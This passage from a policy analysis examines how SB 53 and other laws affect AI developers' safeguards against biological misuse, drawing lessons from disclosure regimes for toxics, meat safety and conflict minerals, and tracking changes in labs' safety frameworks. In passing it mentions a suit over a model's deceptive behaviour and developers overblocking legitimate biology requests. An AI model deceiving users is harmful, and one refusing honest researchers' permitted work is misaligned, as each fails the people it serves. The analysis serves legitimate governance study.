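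The researchers concluded on the policy site VoxEU that penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties, since the market does not punish these. Contrary to this advice, SB 53's maximum penalty is tiny compared with the revenue of the companies it covers, even though the law deals with harm that falls mainly on third parties.

### Lawsuits by victims

Someone injured in an attack could sue the developer for negligence, and the developer's published framework could help their case. The victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the injury. If the framework sets a threshold for biological weapons, the developer can't easily argue that it could not have foreseen such misuse. If the developer skipped a safeguard it had promised, the victim could point to a precaution that the company considered worthwhile.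 Courts often accept a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, though breaking them does not prove negligence.

The state laws do not authorize such suits, but they leave room for them under other laws. SB 53 does not limit rights or remedies under other laws, and only the attorney general can seek its penalty. New York's act expressly says that it gives private individuals no right to sue, as Morrison Foerster notes. A victim in either state would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law, where the published documents would be evidence.

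This route bears more directly on misuse than any other, but it gives companies only a weak incentive before an attack. In the earlier example of a $100 billion attack, the developer expected to bear 5% of the damage, which made the safeguards worth $5 million a year to it. If a published framework made it easier for victims to win and raised that share to 25%, the safeguards would be worth $25 million a year. That would pay for a cheap probe, but classifiers at 1% would cost Alder four times as much. A company also cannot pay more than it is worth, so bankruptcy limits how much it can lose from a very large attack.

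Plaintiffs have begun to try this kind of argument. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* gives a plaintiff's account of a federal suit that accuses OpenAI of negligent design and of removing safety measures it had once considered essential. The plaintiff relies on internal documents and public statements by former safety researchers. The harms in the suit include misinformation and deceptive behaviour by the model, so it does not test how a court would treat a crime committed by a customer. In a case about such a crime, the court would have to decide whether the customer's choice to commit it relieved the developer of responsibility, and the developer would argue that the customer could have got the same help elsewhere.

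### Misleading statements and consumer law

If Alder falsely tells the public that a classifier checks every biology request, the state can sue without waiting for an attack. SB 53 prohibits such a statement, but the penalty is again at most $1 million per violation. Consumer protection law has smaller penalties, though a court may count many more violations. At California's $2,500 per violation, 200,000 violations would add up to $500 million. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026), so 50,000 violations could reach the same total. The largest chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so a court that counted each misled customer as a violation could reach either number.

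California's suit against OpenAI is the clearest recent example of a state using a company's safety claims against it. Attorney General Rob Bonta's accusation concerns internal tests, but he could make the same argument about a biology filter. The company would probably answer that a claim about virology did not influence people who use a chatbot for homework or email. Consumer law protects people from being misled, and most potential victims of an attack never bought anything from the company.

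Florida's case goes further by naming OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General wants him held personally liable for harm to people in the state, and an executive who would have to pay himself may care about a sum that his company could ignore. The suit covers negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance as well as consumer protection. But the harms it alleges include young people becoming addicted to ChatGPT, so it mostly concerns OpenAI's own users and would give the company little reason to spend more on weapons classifiers.

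Neither state has won its case, so the threat remains uncertain. OpenAI will spend money and management time on both suits whatever the outcome, and *R* should include that spending. The suits also show that an attorney general's older powers can threaten a large developer more than the new acts do, at least when the alleged harm affects customers or has been in the news.

### Investors and buyers

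Disclosure gives investors and buyers information, but most have little reason to act on it. A pension fund could compare two companies' published frameworks and ask why only one promises outside testing of its biology filter. It would press the point if it expected a weak filter to lower the value of its shares. The British evidence suggests it would not expect this until someone had been hurt or a regulator had threatened a penalty more severe than a fine, such as a European ban on sales.

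Most private buyers are in a similar position, since a virology filter does almost nothing for a customer such as a bank. New York's public list of registered developers will not help them much either, because it shows that a company has filed its statement but not whether its safeguards work.

Governments have more reason than other buyers to demand safeguards, because they would have to deal with an attack on the public. A health department could refuse to buy from a developer that had not let outsiders test its biology filter, and losing public contracts could cost the developer more than a $1 million fine. SB 53 doesn't direct state agencies to do this. There is very little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that investors or buyers have required weapons safeguards before committing money.

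### Whistleblowers

Employees who report a broken promise affect *p* rather than *R*. If a tester's report raised Alder's chance of being penalised from 2% to 20%, the expected cost of the maximum fine in Europe would rise from $30 million to $300 million, enough to justify classifiers that cost 1% of inference spending. In California, the expected cost of a single violation would rise from $20,000 to $200,000. Protecting whistleblowers therefore deters far more where the penalty is already large.

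Under the text of SB 53 that the California Legislature passed, an employee who takes that risk and suffers retaliation can sue and can also ask the court for a temporary order against the company. The court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues into silence, and the order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. Companies must either post a notice of these rights at work or send one every year and make sure that the employees concerned acknowledge it.

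SB 53's whistleblower protections apply directly to misuse, since they cover employees who test a biology filter, though not contractors who do the same work. No whistleblower case under the act has become public. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports his office has reviewed, which should give the first indication of whether anyone uses the procedure.

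Staff have influenced litigation by speaking publicly, though. Bonta's complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. A public warning can help show that a company knew about a danger, but a prosecutor would need someone with access to the records to prove that a particular filter was switched off.

### Effects inside the company

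A good objection to this arithmetic is that a company's decisions come out of disagreements among its staff. Alder's product managers want a faster launch, its finance staff want lower computing costs, and its safety team wants to keep the classifiers. Without a law, the head of safety has to argue about the probability of an attack that has never happened. If the company has promised to use the classifiers and the law makes it keep its promises, she can say that switching them off would be illegal. The company's lawyers then have a reason to support her, and the managers who want the saving have to go on record as approving a violation.

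The size of the fine matters less for this effect. Large companies usually have staff whose job is to prevent violations, and most executives don't want to explain a deliberate violation to a board or an attorney general. SB 53's quarterly reports of employees' concerns reinforce this, because a director who has read that the biology filter is off can no longer claim not to know.

The events of 2026 give this argument mixed support. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex shows that someone at OpenAI considered whether the release matched the framework, but the company settled the question by reading its promise narrowly. A legal duty gives lawyers more influence, and they may use it to find a permissible way to launch rather than to support the safety team.

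Bonta's complaint is less encouraging. In it, he blames the Hugging Face attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety. SB 53 had been in force for six months by then. If the allegation is right, the new duty did not give cautious staff enough power to stop the tests. These are contested claims about one company, and the policies it allegedly broke may not have been part of its published framework. Outsiders also cannot count the violations that a legal duty prevented.

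Testimony from inside the companies would be the best evidence of whether these laws change decisions, but there is little of it. Amodei gave a moral reason, not a legal one, for keeping Anthropic's classifiers, and the employees Bonta quotes were describing a danger. Neither account shows that a law changed a decision. A survey asking safety staff whether they had won an argument since January 2026 by citing SB 53 would be much more useful, even if the answers were anonymous and somewhat self-serving.

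The law may also protect a careful company from being undercut. At 5% of inference spending, Alder's classifiers cost 1% of its revenue, so a rival without them could charge about 1% less, which would not attract many customers. A rival that did not block biology requests would have a much larger advantage, because it could also win the drug companies that Alder turns away. Barmann reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive AI bill in Congress. Large developers may want rules that bind their competitors, or one national rule instead of several state ones.

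SB 53 gives Alder only part of that protection, because a rival that never promised to filter biology requests can still sell to the customers Alder loses, and a rival that did promise can rewrite its framework. In Europe, Alder could expect the Commission to hold its rivals to the same duty to mitigate the risk, if the Commission has the staff and the will to check.

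## What has mandated disclosure achieved in other industries?

For about forty years, governments have required companies to publish information or write safety plans, and researchers have measured what some of these laws achieved. Most of the evidence comes from laws on toxic chemicals, food processing and minerals mined in war zones. The laws with better results either showed companies how to save money or gave inspectors a regular presence inside plants, and California's SB 53 does neither.

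### The Toxics Release Inventory

A 1986 act required American manufacturers to report their annual releases of about 300 toxic chemicals. Anyone can look up a plant's figures in the resulting Toxics Release Inventory, but the act doesn't limit the releases. According to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures quoted by the Mackinac Center, a think tank, releases of the original chemicals later fell 42%, or nearly 1.5 billion pounds, below their 1988 level. Researchers have disputed how much of that fall was real and how much of it disclosure caused.

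Companies report their own estimates, which can be wrong. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show matching reductions.

The researchers also checked the first digit of each reported number. In many natural collections of figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Invented or carelessly estimated figures often depart from it. The reports for lead and nitric acid did, which suggests that plants were not estimating those two heavily regulated chemicals accurately. Errors can also make pollution look worse than it is. ProPublica reporters investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it did not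 exist.

The cause of the fall is harder to establish. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) lists two studies that found strong evidence that the inventory worked and two that found little or no effect on total releases. One reason for the disagreement is that the Clean Air Act, which sets binding standards, covers chemicals that make up about half of all reported releases by weight. A plant that cut those emissions may have been complying with the Act rather than responding to disclosure. In a study of oil refineries, Bui concluded that public disclosure may have contributed to the decline but was not its only cause. The inventory probably did some good, but much less than the 42% fall suggests.

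### Plans that companies did not have to carry out

In the 1990s, 14 states went further and made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it. Massachusetts did not require a plant to follow its plan and kept the plans secret, so neighbours could not press for action either.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. Plants in states with planning laws cut their toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste.

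Her earlier work had found that releases in the planning states were already lower before the laws took effect, according to *Leveraging the Private Sector*, Speir's 2007 review of a book of such studies. A simple comparison between states is therefore misleading. Following the same plants over time accounts for that difference, but a state that was already improving faster might have continued to do so without the law.

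*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains why requiring companies to make a plan might work even if the law doesn't require them to carry it out. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that studying its waste will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the company, so it won't voluntarily do one that costs $150,000. If a law forces it to do the study and it finds the saving, it will make the change without further pressure, because the change is now profitable.

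If carrying out the plan would lose money, the expected penalty for not doing so has to exceed the loss, as in Becker's account of deterrence. About 80% of the Massachusetts plants in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans, which suggests that many of the projects paid for themselves, since wasted chemicals cost money.

A biology filter almost never pays for itself. A developer that studies the problem may find a cheaper filter, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did, but even that filter costs money. The pollution plans are therefore weak evidence that writing a framework would lead a reluctant AI company to install a filter.

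Massachusetts also credits its law with helping to cut toxic chemical use by 41% and toxic emissions by 87% between 1990 and 1999. Coglianese and Lazer point out that many other New England states without comparable programmes also did better than the national average, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

Bui and Kapon studied a wider group of state programmes, including technical advice, grants, awards, and fees and penalties linked to reporting. They followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that the programmes reduced the average factory's yearly releases by 11% to 15%. Non-reporting penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Technical advice reduced releases only of chemicals with no binding limits under other laws. Both results suggest that these programmes fill gaps in ordinary regulation but do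 not replace it.

Speir's review describes Robert Kagan's study of 14 pulp mills, which supports the same conclusion. Mills whose managers were committed to the environment released a quarter to a third as much water pollution as mills whose managers complied reluctantly. Yet the industry's largest gains over time came when governments tightened their standards. Even the committed managers rarely moved far ahead of their competitors, because of the cost.

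### Plans that inspectors enforce

Food safety rules are a closer match to SB 53, because the company writes its own plan and must then follow it. Under the US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rules, a meat plant has to identify the hazards in its process, choose the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and record whether it stays within the limits. For example, if the plan requires cooked meat to reach a certain temperature, the plant must log the temperature and say what it will do with a batch that falls short.

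The results were fairly good. Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the kind of meat. Illness from the seven main food-borne bacteria the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

Many of the plans were still poor. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the company had not analysed its hazards completely. The department keeps inspectors in every meat plant who could check whether workers were following the plan, but most lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good. The Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, and most processors' plans still broke the rules after three years.

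In addition to the plans, the department set limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* and tested the meat, so it would have caught a plant with contaminated chicken even if its plan looked good.

Chemical plants must also write plans to prevent accidents, under a 1992 workplace-safety rule and a 1996 EPA rule. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40% fall in the industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997, but the first rule came five years into that period and the second had barely started by its end. In 2007, Speir still considered it an open question whether the EPA's programme had improved safety.

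### Conflict minerals and modern slavery

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 used disclosure to protect people far from the reporting companies. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were earning money from tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold. Hoping to cut off this income, Congress required companies that used these minerals to investigate where they came from and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that discovers its purchases paid for violence faces no sanction and only has to report it.

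The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed the law since it passed. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) compared the parts of eastern Congo that the rule probably affected most with parts it affected less, from July 2004 to December 2022, allowing for mineral prices, past violence and rainfall. It found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence. Violence seems to have spread around small gold mines. In the average affected territory with such mines, the monthly chance of a violent event rose by 43% to 95% compared with the years before the act. After the SEC objected to some of its methods, GAO made adjustments, which did not materially change its findings.

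The likely explanation is that armed groups moved to gold mines. Gold is easy to smuggle, and much of Congo's gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the SEC's rule does not apply. A 2024 study that GAO cites found that after companies began filing disclosures, conflict became less likely around tin, tungsten and tantalum mines and more likely around gold mines. Another study found 42% to 51% fewer workers at the tin, tungsten and tantalum mines, and its author suggests that some who lost their jobs joined armed groups.

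The reports contained little that a buyer could use. GAO examined a random sample of 100 filings from 2023 and estimated that 62% of the companies that investigated in depth still could not say where their minerals came from. The law had also become weaker in 2014, when a federal appeals court held that requiring companies to say their products had not been found "conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then said that a company needed an independent audit only if it chose to call its products conflict free.

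Laws on modern slavery require even less. Britain's Modern Slavery Act, as passed in 2015, requires large companies to publish a yearly statement of what they have done to keep slavery out of their supply chains, but a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. California's 2010 supply-chain law requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose "to what extent, if any" they check their suppliers. SB 53 is stronger than both because it requires developers to act on what they publish.

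### When disclosure changes conduct

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that for disclosure to work, people must receive the information when they are making a choice, understand it, and choose differently because of it. The company must then notice and change its behaviour to win them back. Los Angeles makes restaurants display a hygiene grade at the door, so diners can see a bad grade and go elsewhere, and owners can see that they are losing customers.

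In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because most people do not read disclosures, do not understand those they read, and cannot use what they understand. They say lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks cheap and provokes less opposition than other rules. They focus mainly on documents for ordinary people, such as loan terms and medical consent forms, so their argument applies less to a framework that specialists read. Their account of why lawmakers like disclosure fits the history of SB 53 fairly well.

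These accounts and the cases above suggest four conditions for success:

| Law | Comparable figures | Audience able to act | Visible outcomes | Outside check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, pounds of each chemical | Neighbours, press, investors | Partly, through air monitors | Weak | Large reported fall, with size and cause in dispute |
| State pollution plans | No, and secret in Massachusetts | The plants' own managers | Partly, through the inventory | Certified planners in Massachusetts | Larger falls at covered plants |
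| Meat-safety plans | Yes, bacteria tests | Government inspectors | Yes | Inspectors in every plant | Less *Salmonella*, many poor plans |
| Conflict-minerals reports | No, origins often unknown | Few buyers | Yes, violence data | Audits mostly optional | No fall in violence |

### Do misuse safeguards meet the conditions?

Figures for lead pollution can be compared across factories because a pound of lead is the same at each one. The nearest equivalent for a misuse filter is the share of attacks that get through, which is hard to compare across developers unless the same testers attack every model with the same effort.

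Publishing a ranking of AI models' misuse filters by strength would show attackers which model to try. Pollution disclosure did not have this problem, because nobody can use a factory's emissions figure to make it pollute more. SB 53 lets companies redact sensitive details, but the public then loses the information it needs to compare safeguards. A regulator could instead receive the full results and publish a weak score only after the company had fixed the weakness.

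**Who can act on disclosures.** British evidence on financial penalties suggests that customers and investors have little reason to act on a weak virology filter. Other developers may be a better audience. Bui and Kapon found that ideas for cutting pollution spread mainly between factories in the same industry, and much less between neighbouring states. An engineer who reads how a competitor's cheap probe works can copy it, so disclosure could lower the cost of good safeguards. But this helps only companies that want a filter.

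Unsafe food causes about 5,000 deaths a year in the United States, by an estimate that Coglianese and Lazer quote, so officials can see whether food safety is improving. Mass-casualty misuse is too rare for them to judge progress this way. If a good filter leaves a 1% chance of an attack each year and a poor one leaves 2%, the chance of ten years without an attack is about 90% with the good filter and 82% with the poor one. Ten years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence of which filter a company had.

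Regulators of pipelines and offshore oil also have difficulty telling whether their rules prevent catastrophes. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) warns that trends in incident reports may not show this, and finds a lack of systematic research on which kinds of safety rules work.

Meat inspectors measured bacteria, which are common, instead of deaths, which are rarer and harder to trace. Attack tests could serve the same purpose for AI. Reports of smaller failures would also help. Chemical plants have to report their accidents, and this allowed researchers to learn that plants whose parent companies carry more debt have more accidents. SB 53 will produce few findings of this kind, since most of its reporting duties begin only after someone has been hurt.

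Inspectors helped even when the plans were poor, and penalties worked only where regulators could measure the pollution. Insurers have sometimes done the checking instead. Speir recounts how, after a steamboat explosion killed more than 1,200 people in 1865, an insurer began to require boiler inspections and paid for research into safer designs. A later voluntary scheme for chemical risks failed because insurers thought the risk too ambiguous to offer discounts, and the risk of a biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help is even more ambiguous.

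### Where the analogy breaks

A food plant's safety plan has to deal with bacteria, broken equipment and tired workers, while a misuse safeguard has to deal with people who look for its weak points and change their methods when a method fails. Attackers can also switch developers, much as the armed groups in Congo moved to the mineral that was hardest to trace. They can use a model below SB 53's computing threshold, or one whose weights anyone can download. Good conduct by the covered companies may therefore reduce the total danger by less than those companies' records suggest.

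Honest researchers could also be harmed, like the miners who lost their work. Some buyers apparently found it easier to avoid central Africa than to investigate each mine, and a developer may find it easier to block all biology requests than to build a precise filter. SB 53 does not limit such overblocking.

In other respects AI should be easier to regulate than food or chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer argue that compulsory planning is most useful when companies differ too much for one technical standard and regulators cannot easily measure results. Frontier developers are few, and at least two have independently developed similar filters. Rapid technical change is still a reason not to prescribe a particular filter, but a rule could require every filter to withstand a set level of attack.

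Close supervision is also easier when there are few sites to supervise. The American workplace rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, too many for officials to read every plan closely. North Sea offshore oil regulators together oversee fewer than 500 installations, and the British and Norwegian regulators have relatively large staffs. According to the National Academies, these two review each operator's safety plan in detail, and British officials spend days on a platform talking to workers and watching them work. A government could do the same at a few AI companies if it could hire people able to evaluate a biology filter.

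## Does making companies' own safety frameworks binding strengthen them?

Before 2026, a developer in California could drop a promise from its safety framework and usually face nothing worse than criticism. Under SB 53, a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This might make companies more careful to keep their promises, but it might also lead them to promise very little.

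### Why it might help

In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53 and argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning commitments "once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies".

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model in 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. A draft of that framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on cybersecurity tests. The final version, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out. If SB 53 had covered xAI then, releasing the model without a report would have been illegal. xAI would also have had to publicly explain why it removed the thresholds, at least if the draft counted as its framework.

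The law could also lead companies without a framework to write one. Twenty companies had joined the commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which included publishing a framework, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A company with good safeguards would also benefit if the law stopped its rivals from dropping theirs, but that depends on what the rivals wrote in their frameworks.

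### Why it might hurt

Alder, the hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion, already runs a classifier on every biology request and is deciding whether to promise this in its framework. Suppose that in any year there is a 20% chance that an engineer's mistake leaves one product uncovered and, if that happens, a 10% chance that California finds out and imposes the maximum fine for one violation, $1 million. The promise then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $20,000 a year.

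That is far too little to affect a decision about a classifier that costs $100 million. But changing "we will" to "we may" costs nothing, so avoiding even a $20,000 loss is a reason to do it. Small penalties can therefore lead companies to weaken their written commitments without improving their safety practices. The risk of negligence suits adds to the pressure to soften commitments, since a broken promise would count against the company.

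Companies also have reasons to promise more. A detailed framework helps them recruit safety-minded staff and justify their safeguards to EU regulators, who require it. These benefits are largest for companies that already take misuse seriously, so the companies whose promises the public needs most are probably the most tempted to write vague ones.

OpenAI has already defended itself partly by calling its own safety framework ambiguous, after the Midas Project accused it of breaking that framework with GPT-5.3-Codex.

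### How much the frameworks promised to begin with

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving a firm commitment a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

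Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have improved greatly by borrowing from the others.

The frameworks were much vaguer about misuse filters than about protecting model weights. Combining their best provisions on securing weights would have earned 74%, compared with 40% for their best provisions on safeguards for deployed models. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because security teams could borrow established methods, while filter developers had none. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept.

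These scores measure what companies wrote, so they could underrate a company with strong private practices or overrate one that breaks its promises. The standard is deliberately ambitious and reflects the researchers' judgment. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Still, the study gives a useful baseline. When SB 53 took effect, the documents it made binding contained few promises specific enough for a company to violate.

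One finding supports the worry that companies will promise less if their frameworks are binding. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the leading five developers. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that companies without frontier models face less pressure to carry out what they write, so they can make ambitious promises more easily.

### Softer wording before the laws took effect

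Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside specialists attack its safeguards and said it would immediately notify law enforcement in certain cases. In the August version, xAI makes no commitment to outside testing of safeguards, and says that it "may" give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications and "may notify" the police.

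Google DeepMind changed its threshold for CBRN weapons in September 2025. The earlier text mentioned "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent", which gave outsiders some idea of what a model would have to do to reach the threshold. The new text referred to "uplift in reference scenarios", meaning extra help to an attacker in test cases that Google chooses. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the most critical threats, but Stelling and colleagues scored the new wording as less precise. Both could be right, because a company can have a clear idea of its scenarios without letting the public check them.

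The timing is consistent with companies preparing for legal duties. xAI published its new version 18 days after the EU's obligations for general-purpose models began, and Google published its own a week before Newsom signed SB 53. But competition was also growing, and both companies may have changed their minds about what was practical. Neither company fully explained its changes when it published them, and SB 53 now requires developers to explain such changes.

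### What changed on biological misuse in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest attempt to compare companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine developers, and seven outside experts used it to give letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gives grades from just before SB 53 took effect.

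| Company | Biological or wider misuse threshold before 2026 | What changed in 2026 | Framework grade, December 2025 and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model can "significantly assist" people with basic science training | Separate levels for known and novel weapons | C+, then B- |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Separate framework for legal compliance | C+, then C+ |
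| Google DeepMind | "Uplift in reference scenarios" that adds severe harm | Earlier warning level and stronger protection for weights | C+, then C |
| Meta | Model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | More detail on threats, but reviewers found chemistry and biology inadequate | D+, then C- |
| xAI | No threshold comparable with the draft's, only a warning that AI could "lower the barrier to entry" | Reviewers found no procedure linking thresholds to release | D+, then D |
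| Mistral | No published framework | No published framework | Not graded, then F |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, keeps the vaguer wording for its critical CBRN threshold. It adds a lower level for models that could help with attacks causing "significant but not severe harm", so Google now has to assess and reduce the danger sooner. It also recommends stronger security for models at the critical level, such as background checks, insider-risk teams and tests that imitate well-resourced attackers.

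*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes both changes but notes that Google does not explain where "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins. It also finds the new governance section thin because the section does not state who can block a release. Google reorganised the framework into a five-step process, which the author thinks makes it easier to see how the company meets its regulatory obligations. This is some of the better evidence that the laws affected a framework's content, though they seem to have affected mostly its structure.

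Under OpenAI's April 2025 thresholds, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is rated High for biology if it helps anyone with a basic technical background to "create known biological or chemical threats", measured against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date stops the threshold from rising each time a new model makes dangerous help more common.

Meta's test is the reverse of OpenAI's in this respect. If a model must "uniquely" enable an attack to reach Meta's threshold, one that gives the same help as a rival's may never reach it. The experts on the 2026 Index said Meta's analysis of threats was strong but complained that it did not disclose its thresholds. New York's requirement for detail may force Meta to disclose more from January 2027, if its models have crossed the law's computing threshold.

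Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, the four companies without a framework, had still not published one by June, so the first benefit that supporters expected from binding frameworks has not appeared in this group. The developers that SB 53 most clearly covered already had frameworks. Mistral's F is based on public evidence, and the company might have a framework that outsiders cannot see, because the EU's Code of Practice, which it has signed, does not always require publication.

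Small changes in the grades mean little because not every expert graded every area, experts could weigh the evidence as they liked, and the panel gained a member between the two editions. Google's grade fell after it added a tier and strengthened its security, while Anthropic's rose after it dropped its best-known commitment. The reviewers gave separate reasons for both judgments, but the grades are a poor measure of whether safeguards against biological misuse improved.

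The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the laws, because models became more dangerous during the same months. That would have led a responsible company to add tiers and tighten security anyway. At most, the texts support the conclusion that SB 53 did not lead companies to visibly weaken their misuse thresholds in its first six months.

### One framework for the law, another for everything else

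Anthropic responded to the new duty by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company manages CBRN threats, cyberattacks and loss of control for the purposes of SB 53 and other regulations. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains "our voluntary safety policy", which Anthropic says will reflect the practices it thinks best even where they go beyond the law.

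According to TensorFeed, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework as its voluntary policy. Google DeepMind appears to have kept a single document. The GovAI post supports that choice and argues that the other two companies did not need separate documents.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary safety policy alongside their binding framework. If ambitious commitments created a risk of lawsuits, lawyers would remove them. A voluntary policy lets a company try out stricter standards before it is sure it can always meet them.

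The drawback is that the binding document may be the less demanding one. Stelling and colleagues could have scored either of Anthropic's frameworks, and they chose the voluntary one because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic can rewrite that policy whenever it likes, and the 30-day rule on justifying changes arguably does not apply to it. A state lawyer could argue that any published plan for managing catastrophic risk is a safety framework, whatever the company calls it, but nobody has tested that argument in court. The ban on misleading statements should still apply to both documents, so a company could not lawfully claim to follow a voluntary policy that it was ignoring.

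### The retreat from pausing

Anthropic used this freedom within eight weeks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the pledge covered release as well as development. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer promised to pause unilaterally.

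Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider it had acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. SB 53 had been in force since 1 January, so Anthropic evidently did not think the act had solved the problem. That is unsurprising, since nothing in it would make a rival pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added regular risk reports with outside review, a safety roadmap and commitments that depend on competitors. The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

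Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing long explanations, which made its change easier to judge than the unexplained edits at xAI and Google. Anthropic had argued in December that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly retreating from their safety commitments. It made this retreat publicly, but if its voluntary policy falls outside the 30-day rule, the act did not require it to.

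The experts on the 2026 Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier pledges, and one reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But the Future of Life Institute notes that all three made their support conditional on other well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

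Dropping a pledge to pause training does not necessarily weaken a company's protections against misuse. A model in training has no customers, so pausing would do little to prevent a customer from making a weapon, though it would limit the damage a thief could do with the weights. The decision whether to release a model with inadequate filters matters more. Anthropic released Fable 5 more than three months after it dropped its pledge, and blocked far more biology requests on it than on earlier models.

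But the pause was also a backstop, because a company that cannot build a good enough filter needs some rule that keeps the model off the market. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, made such a promise in July. She told reporters for Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if a model reached a critical level without appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching". She said Google's models had not reached that level.

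Her promise sounds firmer than Google's written text, which lets the company consider rivals' safeguards when it decides whether its own are adequate. The promise may have legal weight under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, though a court would have to decide what "appropriate" meant.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several companies, including Google, have frameworks that let them relax their safeguards if others do. Google's 2026 version states that if other public models are equally capable and have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also lower its security level if comparable models have weaker protection.

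Similar wording appeared elsewhere before SB 53 took effect. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, according to the Index's reviewers. Meta's use of the word "uniquely" has much the same effect.

A serious argument for these clauses is that if an attacker can get the same help from an unfiltered model, a second company's filter protects nobody and drives away honest researchers. Google similarly writes that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

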